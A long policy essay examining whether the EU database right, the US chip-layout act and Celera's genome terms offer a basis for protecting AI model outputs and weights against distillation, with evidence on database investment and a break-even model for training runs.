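A developer's best reply is that the model obtains its answers from information that already existed in its training text. This argument works better for an answer that repeats a known fact than for a new program written for one customer. The developer could also compare the model to an instrument and its answers to recorded readings. Fisher and colleagues say the legal status of recorded data is unclear, which leaves some room for this comparison. It is not very convincing, though, because a thermometer measures a temperature that already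 exists, while an answer does not exist until the model writes it. Chambers warns that the line between creating and obtaining may matter particularly for synthetic data and model-generated labels, but does not say on which side they fall. The Court of Justice has not settled the question.

A developer that selected its model's best answers, paid experts to check them and published the result would have a better claim. The checking and presentation might count as separate investments, unless a court treated them as the last step in creating the data, as it did with the Horseracing Board's checks. If the claim succeeded, the right would protect the published dataset against copying, but it would not stop a rival from collecting the model's answers to its own prompts.

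A data vendor that collects other people's conversations with Claude, removes duplicates and checks the answers is gathering material that already exists. If the vendor were European and invested enough, it could own a database right in the collection, while Anthropic had none. The vendor could not use the right to stop others from collecting the same conversations independently, because the right does not extend to the contents.

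Even if a court accepted that the investment qualified, the developer would have to show that the distiller took a substantial part of the database. The Court compares the amount taken with the size of the database, but a model can write an unlimited number of answers, so there is no complete set to compare it with. Even 16 million exchanges might be a small share of the log of a service with millions of users. The answers' value to a rival would not count, because the Court looks at how much qualifying investment went into the part taken. Repeated querying would infringe only if it could eventually reconstruct a substantial part of the database.

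Developers have a stronger case under the 2021 test. A company that trains on Claude's answers to sell a cheaper substitute comes close to making the "parasitical competing product" mentioned in the directive's preamble. Anthropic would still have to prove a risk to its investment, which is difficult while nobody has measured how much rivals gain from distillation. The distiller could reply that a cheaper or openly available model is the kind of innovative product the Court wanted to protect.

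### Whether weights would qualify

Weights are more like a database in that they form an orderly list and a program can read any one of them by its position, but they are probably not a database under the Court's 2004 reading of "independent". The Court required items that people can separate without affecting the value of their contents, and that have informative value by themselves. An entry in a telephone directory is useful without the others, but a single weight means nothing outside the calculation it belongs to, and changing the other weights changes its effect.

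A developer could argue instead that the information a model has learned is a database. The contents of a database need not be in any physical order, and people can ask a model for a poem or a capital city and often get it. The Munich court's finding that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics gives this argument some support. But the directive requires a systematic arrangement and individual access to each item. A model has no index of the facts it holds, and it may answer the same question differently each time or get it wrong.

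Weights would also face the objection that the developer created them, since they do not exist before training. The developer could reply that it obtained them from a large collection of text, on which it spent a great deal. But that spending would more naturally support a right in the text collection, which may well be a database, than in the weights.

Chambers says that protection differs between the components of an AI system. It accepts that a database right may cover a structured store of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text or other data. That makes sense because each embedding can represent a separate document that a user wants to find. For weights, Chambers expects developers to rely mainly on trade secrets and contracts. No Court of Justice decision appears to exclude weights from the database right, so whether it covers them remains open.

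If weights did qualify, a European developer could act against strangers who copied a leaked file, and could enforce limits on an open-weight model against people who never accepted the licence, because publication does not end the database right. Trade-secret law may not allow either. Distillation would remain outside the right, because a student model contains no substantial part of the teacher's weights.

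### What a right in outputs would have to reverse

The most important change would be to the 2004 rulings, because a right in outputs would have to reward investment in creating data, which the Court deliberately excluded. It would also need a new measure of what counts as taking too much, since a model has no complete set of answers. To help the companies that complain most about distillation, the EU would have to extend the right to American makers or persuade the United States to adopt a similar one. Lawmakers could keep the 2021 test, but developers would then have to prove a risk to their investment in every case. Lawmakers would also need to decide whether customers could still take small parts, which would conflict with developers' current terms.

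The reason for the 2004 limit applies to some model outputs more than others. Only the league can issue the official fixture list, but several companies have models that can repair a faulty program, so a right in Claude's answers would not give Anthropic a monopoly over such repairs. The danger of monopoly is greater when only one model can solve a problem, because its answers are then the only source of the solution. That is also when the developer has most to lose from copying. The concern is strongest for information about the model itself. Claude's answers are the only way to learn how it responds to a request for help with a weapon, so a broad right over them could let Anthropic control the evidence about its own product.

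## Whether the database right increased investment

The legislators who predicted that Europe would invest too little in databases without a new right had some evidence. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 96/9/EC on the legal protection of databases* (2018), figures available when officials drafted the directive suggested that Britain had a significant advantage in producing databases. British copyright protected a compilation if its maker had put enough work into it (the "sweat of the brow" test), while France and the Netherlands protected a database only if it bore the imprint of its author's personality. But this comparison could not separate the effect of Britain's copyright law from that of other advantages, such as publishing in English.

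The Commission has since explained that an exclusive right restricts access to data, so it benefits society only if it leads companies to make additional databases that are worth more than the access users lose. Researchers have looked for these additional databases since 2001. They found one short burst of growth and no lasting increase, but their data were too poor to rule out a modest effect.

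### Counting databases

Because the right needs no registration, there is no official count of protected databases. The European Commission's *DG Internal Market and Services Working Paper* (2005), the first official evaluation of the right, therefore relied on the Gale Directory of Databases, the largest directory of its kind, which has tracked the industry since the 1970s. The number of EU entries in the directory rose from 3,092 in 1998 to 4,085 in 2001, then fell to 3,095 in 2004. The Commission concluded that the right had "no proven impact" on the production of databases.

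The Commission treated the 1998 figure as the level before the directive, but Davison (2007) notes in *Database Protection* that most member states wrote the directive into national law in 1998 and the rest did so by the end of 2000. Companies had also known since 1996 that the right was coming. If some had already started building databases because of it, the 1998 count would include part of the effect, and the comparison with 2004 would understate it.

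An effect of ordinary size could also go unnoticed in these numbers. If the right had permanently added 10 per cent to European production, the directory would have gained about 300 entries. That would be very hard to see in a total that rose by almost 1,000 in three years and then fell by almost 1,000 in the next three.

Entries are also a poor measure of investment. A short list of local dentists and a legal database with millions of judgments each count once, whatever their makers spent on them. A publisher that merged three old products into a better one would lower the count by two, even if it spent more. The directory also leaves out most of the data that companies collect for their own use. The Commission thought this omission mattered less than it might seem, because the right mainly covers businesses that collect data to sell it, and those are the ones Gale lists. Before the 2018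 evaluation, it asked the industry and its own contractor for better statistics, but neither could find any.

The fall after 2001 is a problem for the right's supporters, because it began just as most of the 15 member states had finished adopting the right, when any incentive should have been strongest. Until the European Court of Justice's rulings of November 2004, companies could also hope that the right covered far more than the court then allowed. But many could not have been sure what it covered, since national courts were still interpreting its terms.

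### The comparison with the United States

In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991) that a publisher could copy the listings in a Kansas telephone book, because copyright protects originality and not hard work. Members of Congress later introduced several bills to give databases protection similar to Europe's, but none became law. According to the Commission, this was because American lawmakers thought existing protection was sufficient and worried about creating an indirect property right over data. If the European right worked as its supporters expected, Europe should have gained ground on the United States in database investment.

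Stephen Maurer, a Californian lawyer, tested whether the database right increased investment in a 2001 study for Industry Canada, a Canadian government department. Onsrud (2001), in *Database Protection and Academic Research*, reports that Maurer used the Gale directory to follow 1,164 database providers in Canada, the United States, Britain, Germany and France from 1993 to 2001. He also interviewed academics, officials, lawyers and executives with first-hand knowledge of the directive. When the European countries adopted the right, the numbers of databases and of new companies in the industry both made a one-time jump, but from 1999 growth returned to its earlier rate. The jump in new companies occurred in Britain, France and Germany but not in the United States.

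This is the best evidence that the right had some effect, because it covers the years before and after the right was introduced and includes countries that did not adopt it. A single jump is roughly what an effective right might produce. Companies make some databases that were not quite worth making before, and growth then continues at its old rate from a higher level. A return to the old growth rate therefore does not show that the right failed.

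The 2004 count suggests, however, that the higher level did not last. The new protection alone also does not easily explain the jump in Britain, because British copyright already covered many of these databases and the directive added less there than in France or Germany. Some of the new entrants may have been existing publishers that set up European companies to qualify, though Onsrud does not report how many did.

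Maurer also found drawbacks. Early court decisions gave what he considered excessive protection to telephone directories and event schedules, and created new barriers to combining data from different sources. He advised Canada to wait until the results of Europe's experiment were clearer.

In its 2005 evaluation, the Commission reported that Europe's share of the directory's entries fell from 33 to 24 per cent between 2002 and 2004, while the American share rose from 62 to 72 per cent. It wrote that in the EU the right "appears to have had the opposite effect" to the growth seen in America. These figures cannot support such a strong statement, because all 15 member states had the right in both years. The change therefore does not show what difference the right made. The figures do show that the right was not enough to keep Europe's share from falling.

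For the 2018 evaluation, the Commission's contractor extended the count to 2013, when the directory listed 4,684 databases published in Europe and 14,604 published in the United States. The ratio was one European database to 3.1 American ones, close to the 2004 ratio of one to three. The Commission concluded that the directive had neither closed nor widened the gap. The comparison has no figures for 2005 to 2007, so it is unclear how the two counts changed in those years.

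The European total rose sharply between 2004 and 2008, which the Commission attributed to publishers putting more of their databases online. The Court had already narrowed the right by then, so the rise apparently did not depend on a broad right. The total fell again between 2011 and 2013, although the law had not changed. Something other than the database right probably drove production in both periods, so it is difficult to attribute the earlier changes to the database right.

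### Asking the industry

In August and September 2005 the Commission also sent an online survey to 500 European publishers, data suppliers and other database businesses. Pinsent Masons' *Should Europe repeal its database law* reports that 101 replied. Three-quarters of them knew of the right, and 80 per cent of those, or about 60 per cent of all respondents, felt "protected" or "well protected" by it. IP Updates (2005), a blog on intellectual property, adds that most respondents thought the right had made the law more certain, reduced the cost of protecting databases and created business opportunities.

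Four out of five companies did not reply, and those that valued the right had the most reason to reply. The Commission also invited only the industry, so the results contain almost nothing about the customers who paid for the databases or the rivals who wanted to use them. Even in this favourable sample, a quarter of the companies did not know of the right seven years after most member states had adopted it, so they cannot have invested because of it.

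Respondents' answers about the 2004 rulings are odd. The Court had just excluded a whole class of databases, but 43 per cent expected their own protection to stay the same or improve, and only 36 per cent expected it to weaken or disappear. Yet 54 per cent thought the right would cover fewer databases in general. Many respondents may have collected their data from others, so the rulings would hardly have affected them. Others may not have known what the right gave them.

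For the 2018 evaluation, the Commission held a public consultation and drew on the supporting study by Fisher and colleagues. Their evidence came from an online survey, interviews with 12 database makers and users and seven legal experts, and a 25-person workshop in Brussels in November 2017. At the workshop, they grouped participants at random, then regrouped them as commercial publishers, other businesses and open-access advocates so that each group could try to agree on what mattered most.

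The survey received 237 responses, 145 from makers and users and 92 from experts. Fisher and colleagues note that some were incomplete and warn against treating the sample as representative. The Commission's own paper reports 171 responses, possibly because it excluded the incomplete ones.

| | Commission's survey, 2005 | Public consultation, 2017 | Survey for the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could answer | 500 invited database businesses | Anyone | Makers, users and experts |
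| Replies | 101 | 113 | 237, some incomplete |
| Effect on legal protection | 65% thought it stronger than before the EU harmonised the law | 48% of makers named clearer law as a benefit | 42% of makers reported high or moderate benefits from clearer law |
| Effect on investment | Most thought the right had created business opportunities | 50.8% of owners thought it encouraged investment in data processing or stimulated production | Most owners said it had not influenced their own decisions |

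The two 2017 results on investment are compatible because owners were answering different questions. In the public consultation, they gave their opinion of the right's effect in general, and about half thought it positive. In the survey, they described their own decisions, and most said that the directive had not influenced their investment in collecting or generating data, setting up a database or checking its contents. A company knows its own decisions better than its industry's. Owners also had an interest in telling the Commission that the right mattered to them, so the survey answers carry some extra weight.

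The survey could also have understated the right's effect. It reached companies already making databases, so it could have missed a business that entered the market only because of the right and later closed. An executive asked in 2017 about a decision made in 1999 may not remember the deciding factor. A right can also influence an investment without anyone in the company citing it as a reason, for example by making a bank slightly more willing to lend.

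The answers on investment fit what the experts told the Commission, that companies usually ignore the right when they write contracts and turn to it later, when a dispute reaches court. Among makers who sell or license databases, 65 per cent told Fisher and colleagues that they relied heavily on the right to prevent unauthorised use. This does not show that the right caused the investment, because a company that would have built its database anyway would still value protection against copying.

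Fisher and colleagues offer two reasons why the incentive might have failed. First, many database users had never heard of the right or were unfamiliar with it, so makers doubted that it would stop copying, and many were reluctant to spend what they needed to qualify for it. Second, it was hard to know in advance what would qualify, and a company that cannot predict whether its spending will earn protection has little reason to spend more to get it. The directive requires a "substantial" investment but gives no figure, and more than 40 per cent of respondents who both made and used databases had difficulty telling whether theirs were protected. German courts have set the threshold fairly low, but in an isolated 2013 case France's highest civil court held that investments of €180,000 and €388,279 in two databases over 20 years were not substantial.

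The makers' main reported benefit, legal certainty, seems to conflict with this. They may have meant that one European rule was easier to deal with than a different rule in every country, even if the rule itself was vague. If so, the benefit came from harmonising the law, which the EU could also have done at a lower level of protection. Davison points out that the EU could have ended sweat-of-the-brow copyright in Britain and Ireland without creating a new right.

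### What the publishers could show

Publishers have consistently defended the right. In 2005 they told the Commission that it was crucial to the continued success of their businesses. In 2017 commercial publishers told Fisher and colleagues that they preferred it to the patchwork of protections they have to use outside the EU. Owners told the Commission that they valued being able to enforce the right against people who are not their customers, such as those who scrape a database from the web. Around a third of makers in the survey reported high or moderate benefits from this protection.

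The publishers make a sound case that the right was valuable to them, and it cost them little. About half of the makers in the survey reported no administrative costs. But the directive was meant to bring about databases that would not otherwise exist, and the publishers' case would have been stronger if they had named products they launched because of the right or would have dropped without it. American publishers had to manage with the patchwork, yet they produced about three times as many databases.

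A more serious argument is that the right keeps databases open. Without it, a publisher might still build its database but put it behind passwords and strict contracts, because anyone who reached a public version could copy it. Entry counts would not show this loss of public access. Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission suggested in 2005 that the Court's rulings might lead makers to secure more online databases with access controls. The evidence since then that this happened is weak. In the European Commission's 2022 study, a few interviewees worried that makers would become more protective if machine-generated data were removed from the right, but most survey respondents did not expect users to get less access. These were also predictions, and the study included no observed cases of makers withdrawing data.

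The 2004 rulings provide a partial test, because they removed protection from one kind of database but not others. The Horseracing Board had hoped to license its data for £100 million a year, according to Pinsent Masons, and the rulings ruined that plan. Football leagues also expected to lose money. The Commission observes that the sports bodies kept producing fixture lists and racing data because they need them to hold matches and races. For these databases, the right would have transferred money from bookmakers to sports bodies without adding any data.

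However, the test covers only by-products. A directory publisher that sends researchers to gather addresses has no other business that would pay for them, so copying threatens it more. The Court left such publishers protected, so nobody has observed what they would do without protection.

Fisher and colleagues found that Scandinavian countries allowed many more exceptions to the right than other member states did, similar to those in copyright law. These countries were also relatively successful at producing databases, and the researchers saw no reason to think that the broader exceptions had weakened the incentive to produce them. Scandinavia had protected catalogues before 1996, so its success may have older causes, but the example is some evidence against the idea that a stronger right always brings more databases.

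Member states adopted the directive in different years, so researchers could have compared early adopters with later ones. They could also have compared databases that just qualified for the right with similar ones that just missed. The Commission instead based its conclusions on totals from before and after the right was adopted, alongside those of a country with a larger and mostly English-speaking market.

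The evidence had not improved by 2022. That year's study drew on another survey, interviews with businesses and a workshop with legal experts. The researchers acknowledged that there was little tangible evidence and that they had based their assessment mainly on opinions and on effects that other writers had anticipated. They described the right's efficiency in the wider data economy as unknown, because it still had limited practical importance and companies usually settled matters by contract.

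These results make a large and lasting increase in European database production unlikely, because it should have appeared in the directory or in what owners said about their decisions. A small increase remains possible, as does a shift towards better databases that a count of entries would miss. The right's supporters had the burden of finding such a benefit, and had not done so after more than two decades.

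### Why the right survived

The Commission's 2005 evaluation set out four options without choosing between them: repeal the whole directive, withdraw only the database right, amend the right to clarify its scope, or leave everything as it was. *Evaluation of EU rules on databases*, by the European digital-rights group EDRi, quotes the Commission's view that "further evidence on the usefulness" of the right was needed. The Commission invited comments until 12 March 2006 and then left the directive unchanged.

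Davison thought it was obvious that "the adoption of the Directive was a mistake", because the EU had created a new intellectual property right, with the costs that brings, and the evidence suggested that nobody had benefited. He did not expect the EU to correct the mistake. Onsrud quotes him as saying that undoing legislation is "virtually impossible" once it has passed.

If the directive had been repealed, databases would still have had some legal protection in Europe. Pinsent Masons explains that Britain could have returned to its sweat-of-the-brow copyright and the Scandinavian countries to their older rule protecting catalogues. If the EU had withdrawn only the database right, Britain and Ireland could still have gone back to protecting labour through copyright, while other countries might have relied on laws against unfair copying. In either case, publishers would have faced several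 sets of rules instead of one. Harmonisation was the part of the directive that almost everyone valued, and the Commission named it as the main achievement in both evaluations.

The companies that owned the right also cared about it much more than the people it restricted did. In 2005 the Commission predicted considerable resistance from the database industry if it proposed repeal. There were more users than owners, but each user had less at stake. In the 2017 consultation, which only 113 people and organisations answered, 63.5 per cent of users with an opinion thought the directive's costs outweighed its benefits. In the survey, however, 48 per cent of users reported no additional costs and none reported high ones. Bernier, Busse and Bubela (2023), in *Public Biological Databases and the Sui Generis Database Right*, note that research communities have doubted since the beginning that the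 right encourages database production, and have argued that it discourages useful work with existing data. They think the courts' narrow reading of the right makes biological databases easier to reuse.

That narrow reading also weakened the case for repeal, because removing a right that did little harm was not worth a political fight, even if the right had little benefit. In 2018 the Commission found no significant problem of owners using the right to lock up data, and gave the 2004 rulings much of the credit. Users who wanted data worried more about prices and contract terms than about the database right.

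The directive encouraged this way of thinking by requiring the Commission to check periodically whether the right had caused abuses of a dominant position or other interference with free competition. The Commission also examined investment, but the directive attached no consequence to a lack of benefit. After 1996, the burden of persuasion shifted from supporters, who had needed to convince legislators that the right would help, to opponents, who needed to convince the Commission that it was doing harm. The shortage of data that prevented anyone from proving a benefit also made harm difficult to prove.

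In 2018 Fisher and colleagues advised the Commission that, given the limited evidence of positive effects, it "should not overlook" abolishing the directive. They thought abolition might leave the law no less certain than it already was. In case the Commission kept the directive, they also suggested changes, including shortening protection to five years, renewable without limit for makers who registered and deposited their databases.

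Requiring registration appealed to the right's critics. Communia, an association that defends the public domain, points out in *Database Directive Study* (2018) that the researchers considered registration compatible with international law. The Berne Convention bars countries from making copyright depend on formalities such as registration, but that rule does not apply to the database right. Registration would have limited the right to companies that applied for it and given later evaluators a list of protected databases to count.

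The Commission adopted none of this. It accepted that contracts might already provide enough incentive to produce databases and that the right added little economic value before investment. But it called limited reform "largely disproportionate" because the right caused so few problems, and said that any worthwhile change would have to be substantial and better justified.

The Commission reconsidered the database right for the Data Act, but the 2022 study did not assess repeal in detail. The options it did assess in detail included addressing machine-generated data, widening the exceptions for research, and denying the right to public bodies. Legislators left the right in place for everything except data from connected products.

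## Evidence from chip layouts and gene sequences

The failure to find a lasting increase in European databases may have more to do with databases than with exclusive rights in general. Two American cases help test this. In 1984 Congress gave chip makers a new right in the layouts of their circuits, after hearing much the same argument that AI developers make now. Between 2001 and 2003 the company Celera used contracts to control access to part of the human genome, and an economist later measured how much research other people did on those genes. Nobody seems to have measured whether the chip right increased investment. The genome study has far better data, but they show how much Celera's control hindered later research, not how well it worked as an incentive.

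### A right against cloned chips

*The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (Samuelson and Scotchmer, 2002) gives estimates that by 1983 a new chip cost $40 million to $50 million to develop, while a competitor could clone it in three to six months for $50,000 to $100,000. Cloning therefore cost at most 0.25 per cent of what the original developer had spent. The cloner bought a chip, peeled away its layers and photographed each one. It used the photographs to make masks, the stencils used in manufacturing, and then produced identical chips.

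Trade-secret law could not protect a chip's layout, because anyone who bought the chip could examine it. Patents seldom covered a whole layout. Intel tried to copyright its chips, but the Copyright Office refused to register them because they were useful objects. Intel sued, dropped the case and turned to Congress. Book publishers objected that the compromises in the chip bills, such as a short term of protection and permission to reverse-engineer, would distort copyright for everyone else. Congress created a separate right instead, six years after the first bill.

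The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 lets the owner of an original layout stop others from reproducing it or distributing chips that contain it. Protection lasts ten years from registration or first commercial use anywhere in the world, whichever comes first, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 91*. Competitors may still copy a layout to study it, and they may use what they learn in a new chip if its layout is original. The industry wanted this exception because large customers, including the US government, insisted on a second supplier of compatible chips.

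Congress protected foreign chips only if their makers' countries passed equivalent laws. The European Commission later took the same approach to the database right, which annoyed American database companies.

### Why companies seldom sued

In 2002 Samuelson and Scotchmer knew of only one reported decision under the Act, *Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices* (1992). AMD had spent a lot of time and money on a chip compatible with Brooktree's, and had kept extensive records to prove it. Its designer had planned a memory cell with six or eight transistors, but as a deadline approached he looked at Brooktree's chip again and switched to its ten-transistor arrangement. The appeals court held that a jury could reasonably conclude from the records that AMD had failed repeatedly and then copied. AMD lost despite its effort because a key part of its chip was not original.

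The next major ruling came in *Altera Corp. v. Clear Logic, Inc.* (2005). Altera sold chips that customers could program, and its software turned each customer's design into a file for programming the chip. Clear Logic asked customers for those files and used them to make fixed-function chips that replaced Altera's, as Mondaq's *Rare Decision on Semiconductor Chip Protection Act* explains. A jury found for Altera, which won a judgment of about $30 million. EE Times' *Court broadens IP protections* (2005) reported that the appeals court's ruling revived a "little-used" law by extending it from individual transistors to a chip's architecture.

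Altera also won on a claim that didn't depend on the Act. The jury found that Clear Logic had intentionally induced Altera's customers to break their software licences. An AI developer might bring the same claim against a company that persuaded customers to hand over transcripts of their conversations with a model. The claim would be harder to prove against someone who merely bought transcripts from a vendor, since the developer would have to show that the buyer induced the breach.

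Samuelson and Scotchmer report that most legal commentators thought the Act unimportant, although the lack of lawsuits could also mean that it worked and companies stopped cloning. Commentators noted that chips had become smaller and manufacturing methods had diverged, so photographing a rival's layout no longer produced a working copy. Patents had also become stronger, and chip designers licensed second suppliers more often. In addition, Congress had defined the protected thing as a "mask work", and manufacturing later moved beyond masks. A right in reasoning traces could become outdated in a similar way if developers changed how models reason.

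Some companies apparently still valued the Act, since they registered 6,834 layouts in the United States between 1985 and 1997, including 471 in 1997. Intel, which had asked for the law, registered none. The industry also grew considerably after 1984, and American companies dominated a larger world market. But patents were strengthening at the same time, and many other countries soon passed similar laws, so there is no obvious group of unprotected chip makers for comparison. The Act may have helped the industry, but as with databases, this is unproven.

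### When copying needs a legal remedy

Samuelson and Scotchmer nevertheless think the Act was sound, because cloning had removed the delay and cost that ordinarily protect innovators. A rival normally has to notice a successful product, work out how its maker built it, design its own version and bring that to market. This takes time, during which the first company can sell without competition, and the expense discourages some rivals from trying. When either the delay or the cost is enough for the first company to recover its investment, as it usually is, the law can leave rivals free to copy, and customers get lower prices and improved products. A legal remedy becomes reasonable when copying is so cheap and fast that the innovator cannot recover its costs.

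Their other example is boat hulls. Builders learned to make a mould from a competitor's finished hull and use it to produce identical hulls cheaply. Florida banned the practice, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1989. Samuelson and Scotchmer criticise the Court for largely ignoring the economics, and Florida's law for covering existing designs, requiring no originality and never expiring. Congress passed its own law protecting hulls in 1998.

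They advise legislators to "require convincing evidence" that a method of copying destroys markets before banning it, because established companies may simply want to keep competitors out. They say any ban should reach only parasitic copying, and that it might apply only to future products, require some creativity or expire after a limited time. They also prefer rules about what a copier sells to rules against studying a product, which usually happens in private and spreads knowledge. H.R. 8283, the House bill on distillation, by contrast covers the querying itself and requires no proof of harm.

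AI is changing the costs on which this argument depends. Samuelson and Scotchmer saw little danger in competitors reconstructing a program from the version that customers receive, because the work was so laborious. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) considers what the law should do now that AI can do much of this work. One option is a ban, but the paper warns that open-weight models would do the work even if commercial models refused, and that stopping users would require surveillance of every device. Distillation is somewhat easier to police, because a distiller normally has to send its questions to the developer's own servers, but that advantage disappears once the answers are in circulation.

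In *A Bridge Between Copyright and Patent Law*, Hsieh argues for using the 1984 Act in new ways today. Anyone who wants to use it for AI models would have to show that distillation is as damaging as chip cloning was, and the number of queries alone cannot show that.

### The genes that Celera sequenced first

Sequencing a gene means determining the order of the chemical units in its DNA. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, and in 1996 its laboratories agreed to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera began its own effort in 1999, published an incomplete draft of the genome in February 2001 and then stopped sequencing. The public project continued until April 2003. In the meantime, Celera had 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, about 6 per cent of the genes in a later study.

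Celera controlled these genes mainly through its terms of use. Anyone could view the data free of charge after agreeing not to commercialise or redistribute them, and academics could use them for non-commercial research and publish the results. Companies needed a licence to develop a product. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities and non-profit institutes paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Customers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but Craig Venter, who led Celera, said "They didn't want to wait for it." Some buyers therefore paid millions of dollars for a lead of at most two years, even though Celera could not stop anyone from sequencing the genes independently.

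Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, estimated how this control affected later work. For each gene, she counted the papers linking it to a human trait or disease, and recorded whether scientists had found such a link and how certain it was. She also checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on the gene in 2009, which matters because companies may do research without publishing it.

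Her simplest comparison was between Celera's genes and 2,851 others that the public project sequenced in 2001. Celera's genes did worse on every measure, but the public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so the remaining genes may have been less promising. Williams therefore adjusted for the number of papers on each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000. The last column below shows the shortfall after this adjustment, as a share of the average for all 27,882 genes in her data.

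| Result by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 | Shortfall after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 15% |
| At least a tentative link to a trait | 40.1% | 56.3% | 35% |
| A firmly established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23% |

The adjustment reduced the gap in papers by more than half, so differences between the genes mattered. To account for differences that earlier papers did not reveal, Williams also followed the same genes over time. When the public project sequenced one of Celera's genes, research on it increased and stayed higher. Each gene received about 0.11 fewer papers a year while Celera controlled it, compared with an average of 0.24 papers a year for all genes.

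Her final comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict the year in which it was sequenced. The genes that Celera controlled for the extra year fell behind in known links to traits and had not caught up by 2009. Williams could not reject the possibility that the extra year of control had permanently set research back by a year. Across her tests, she estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and products by roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

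### Doubts about the estimate

The comparison among Celera's own genes deals best with selection bias, but it is also the least precise. The difference in papers was statistically significant only in 2002, and only at the 10 per cent level. The difference in known links was significant in four of the years studied. Celera's control of a gene also ended when the gene entered the public database, so some of the increase in research may have come from scientists having a second, perhaps more convenient, source rather than from being free of Celera's terms.

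Scientists may also have moved to other genes instead of doing less research, in which case the loss to science as a whole would be smaller than the gap between the two groups of genes. Williams acknowledges this, and notes that diverting scientists from more promising work would still be a loss. Celera was also applying for patents, so some companies may have avoided its genes for fear of patents, most of which were never granted.

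The study doesn't estimate how much Celera contributed by entering the race. The public project planned to finish in 2005 but moved its target to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. If Celera entered because it expected to sell the data, and its entry sped up sequencing of the whole genome, the benefit could have exceeded the loss on 1,682 genes. Williams doesn't settle this question, but she concludes that, once Celera had entered, a lump-sum payment to put its genes in the public domain might have been better than letting the company control them.

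Other research on legal control of scientific inputs has mixed results. Williams cites a study of genetically engineered mice in which citations to related papers rose by 20 to 40 per cent after restrictions ended. But *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compares successful and unsuccessful applications for gene patents and finds that, on average, the patents had no quantitatively important effect on later innovation. Exclusive rights therefore don't necessarily cause the kind of harm that Celera's terms did. The harm may depend on how easily later researchers can get permission.

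Williams suggests that licences did not solve the problem for Celera because most companies seem to have negotiated after they had already spent money on research, which weakened their position. They also had to describe their ideas to Celera, which developed its own products and could imitate them. Samuelson and Scotchmer rely on licensing to avoid much of the waste that restrictions cause, so Celera's experience is a reason for caution about their more optimistic cases.

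### How distillation compares

Much like a chip cloner, someone who copies a model's weights does no design work and has an identical product almost immediately. A distiller still has to train a different model. By the standard of the 1984 Act, this looks more like studying a chip to design another than like photographing its layers. Distillation also saves proportionally less, because the outputs replace only part of the work of building a model.

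Congress could still borrow the Act's requirement that the copier make something original, but the test would be hard to apply to models. Judges can compare two circuit layouts, but a distilled student always has different weights from its teacher, so every distiller would pass a test based on weights. A test based on abilities would require a court to decide how much better, or how different, the student had to be. *Brooktree* suggests that the distiller's spending alone should not decide whether the student is original.

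The speed of copying supports the developers' argument better. A distiller can start collecting answers almost as soon as a model comes out, as MiniMax did with Claude. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how long it takes to turn those answers into a competitive product. If it takes only a few months, that could be a large part of the period in which a developer can charge high prices for a new capability. Samuelson and Scotchmer's test would justify a remedy only if the developer could not recover its costs in that time. Even then, ten years of protection would be much longer than necessary.

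The comparison with Celera depends on whether researchers have a substitute. A scientist studying a disease linked to one gene cannot replace it with another, but a programmer who cannot use Claude's answers can often get similar ones from a competing model. Williams's estimate is probably too high for outputs that several developers can supply. It is more relevant where a researcher needs a particular model, either because no other can do the task or because that model is the subject of the research.

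In other respects, Celera's control was less restrictive than an exclusive right in outputs would be. It lasted two years at most, bound only people who accepted the terms and allowed academic research. Even so, some academics may have avoided the data. One scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether she could share it with her graduate students. A university that wants to train a small model on Claude's answers faces similar uncertainty about Anthropic's terms.

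## Whether protection would raise investment in frontier training

The main economic argument for protecting outputs is that developers need to earn back what they spend on training. A developer pays for training before earning anything, and the cost is the same however many customers the model has. Each answer afterwards costs only the computing needed to produce it. A rival that gets similar abilities more cheaply has less to recover, so it can charge less. If this drives prices low enough, the first developer never recovers its spending, and a developer that expects this will not train the model.

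People who design defences against distillation often rely on this argument. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) proposes giving unauthorised users edited reasoning traces that are less useful for training, and credits the method with "reinforcing incentives for continued investment in model development". *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) calls reliable detection "essential for the sustainability of the foundation model ecosystem". Maldonado makes the same point about foreign competitors, who benefit from American research "without making comparable investments". The argument is sound, but whether it applies to a particular model depends on how much the developer earns before rivals catch up and how much it keeps afterwards.

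### When a training run pays

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to train one model. Let *F* be the cost of training and *m* the monthly margin, which is what the model earns each month after the developer has paid to run it. *L* is the lead time in months, *T* is the model's commercial life in months, and *s* is the share of the margin that the developer keeps once rivals have matched the model. The run pays for itself if

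*m*·*L* + *s*·*m*·(*T* − *L*) > *F*

The developer earns *m*·*L* while it has no close rival and *s*·*m*·(*T* − *L*) after that. Legal protection can increase these earnings by lengthening the lead, *L*, or by raising *s* if imitators have to pay or stay out of some markets.

The table gives the total margin for a hypothetical model that costs $1 billion to train, earns $150 million a month and lasts 12 months.

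| Lead time | Developer keeps 30% of its margin after imitation | Developer keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | $540 million | $1,080 million |
| 3 months | $855 million | $1,260 million |
| 6 months | $1,170 million | $1,440 million |
| 12 months | $1,800 million | $1,800 million |

If the developer keeps 30 per cent, it loses money with a three-month lead, breaks even at about 4.4 months, and makes money with a six-month lead. A law that lengthened the lead from three months to six would therefore cause the developer to do a training run it would otherwise skip. If the developer keeps 60 per cent, the run is profitable even when rivals match the model on the day of its release. Protection would then raise the developer's profit at its customers' expense, without changing its decision to train.

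Protection also cannot make a model profitable if too few people want it. At a margin of $80 million a month, this model would earn $960 million over its life even with no imitation, which is less than it cost. With the original margin, a three-month lead and *s* at 30 per cent, protection could make a difference only to runs that cost between $855 million and $1.8 billion. Supporters of a new right need to show that important training runs fall in that range.

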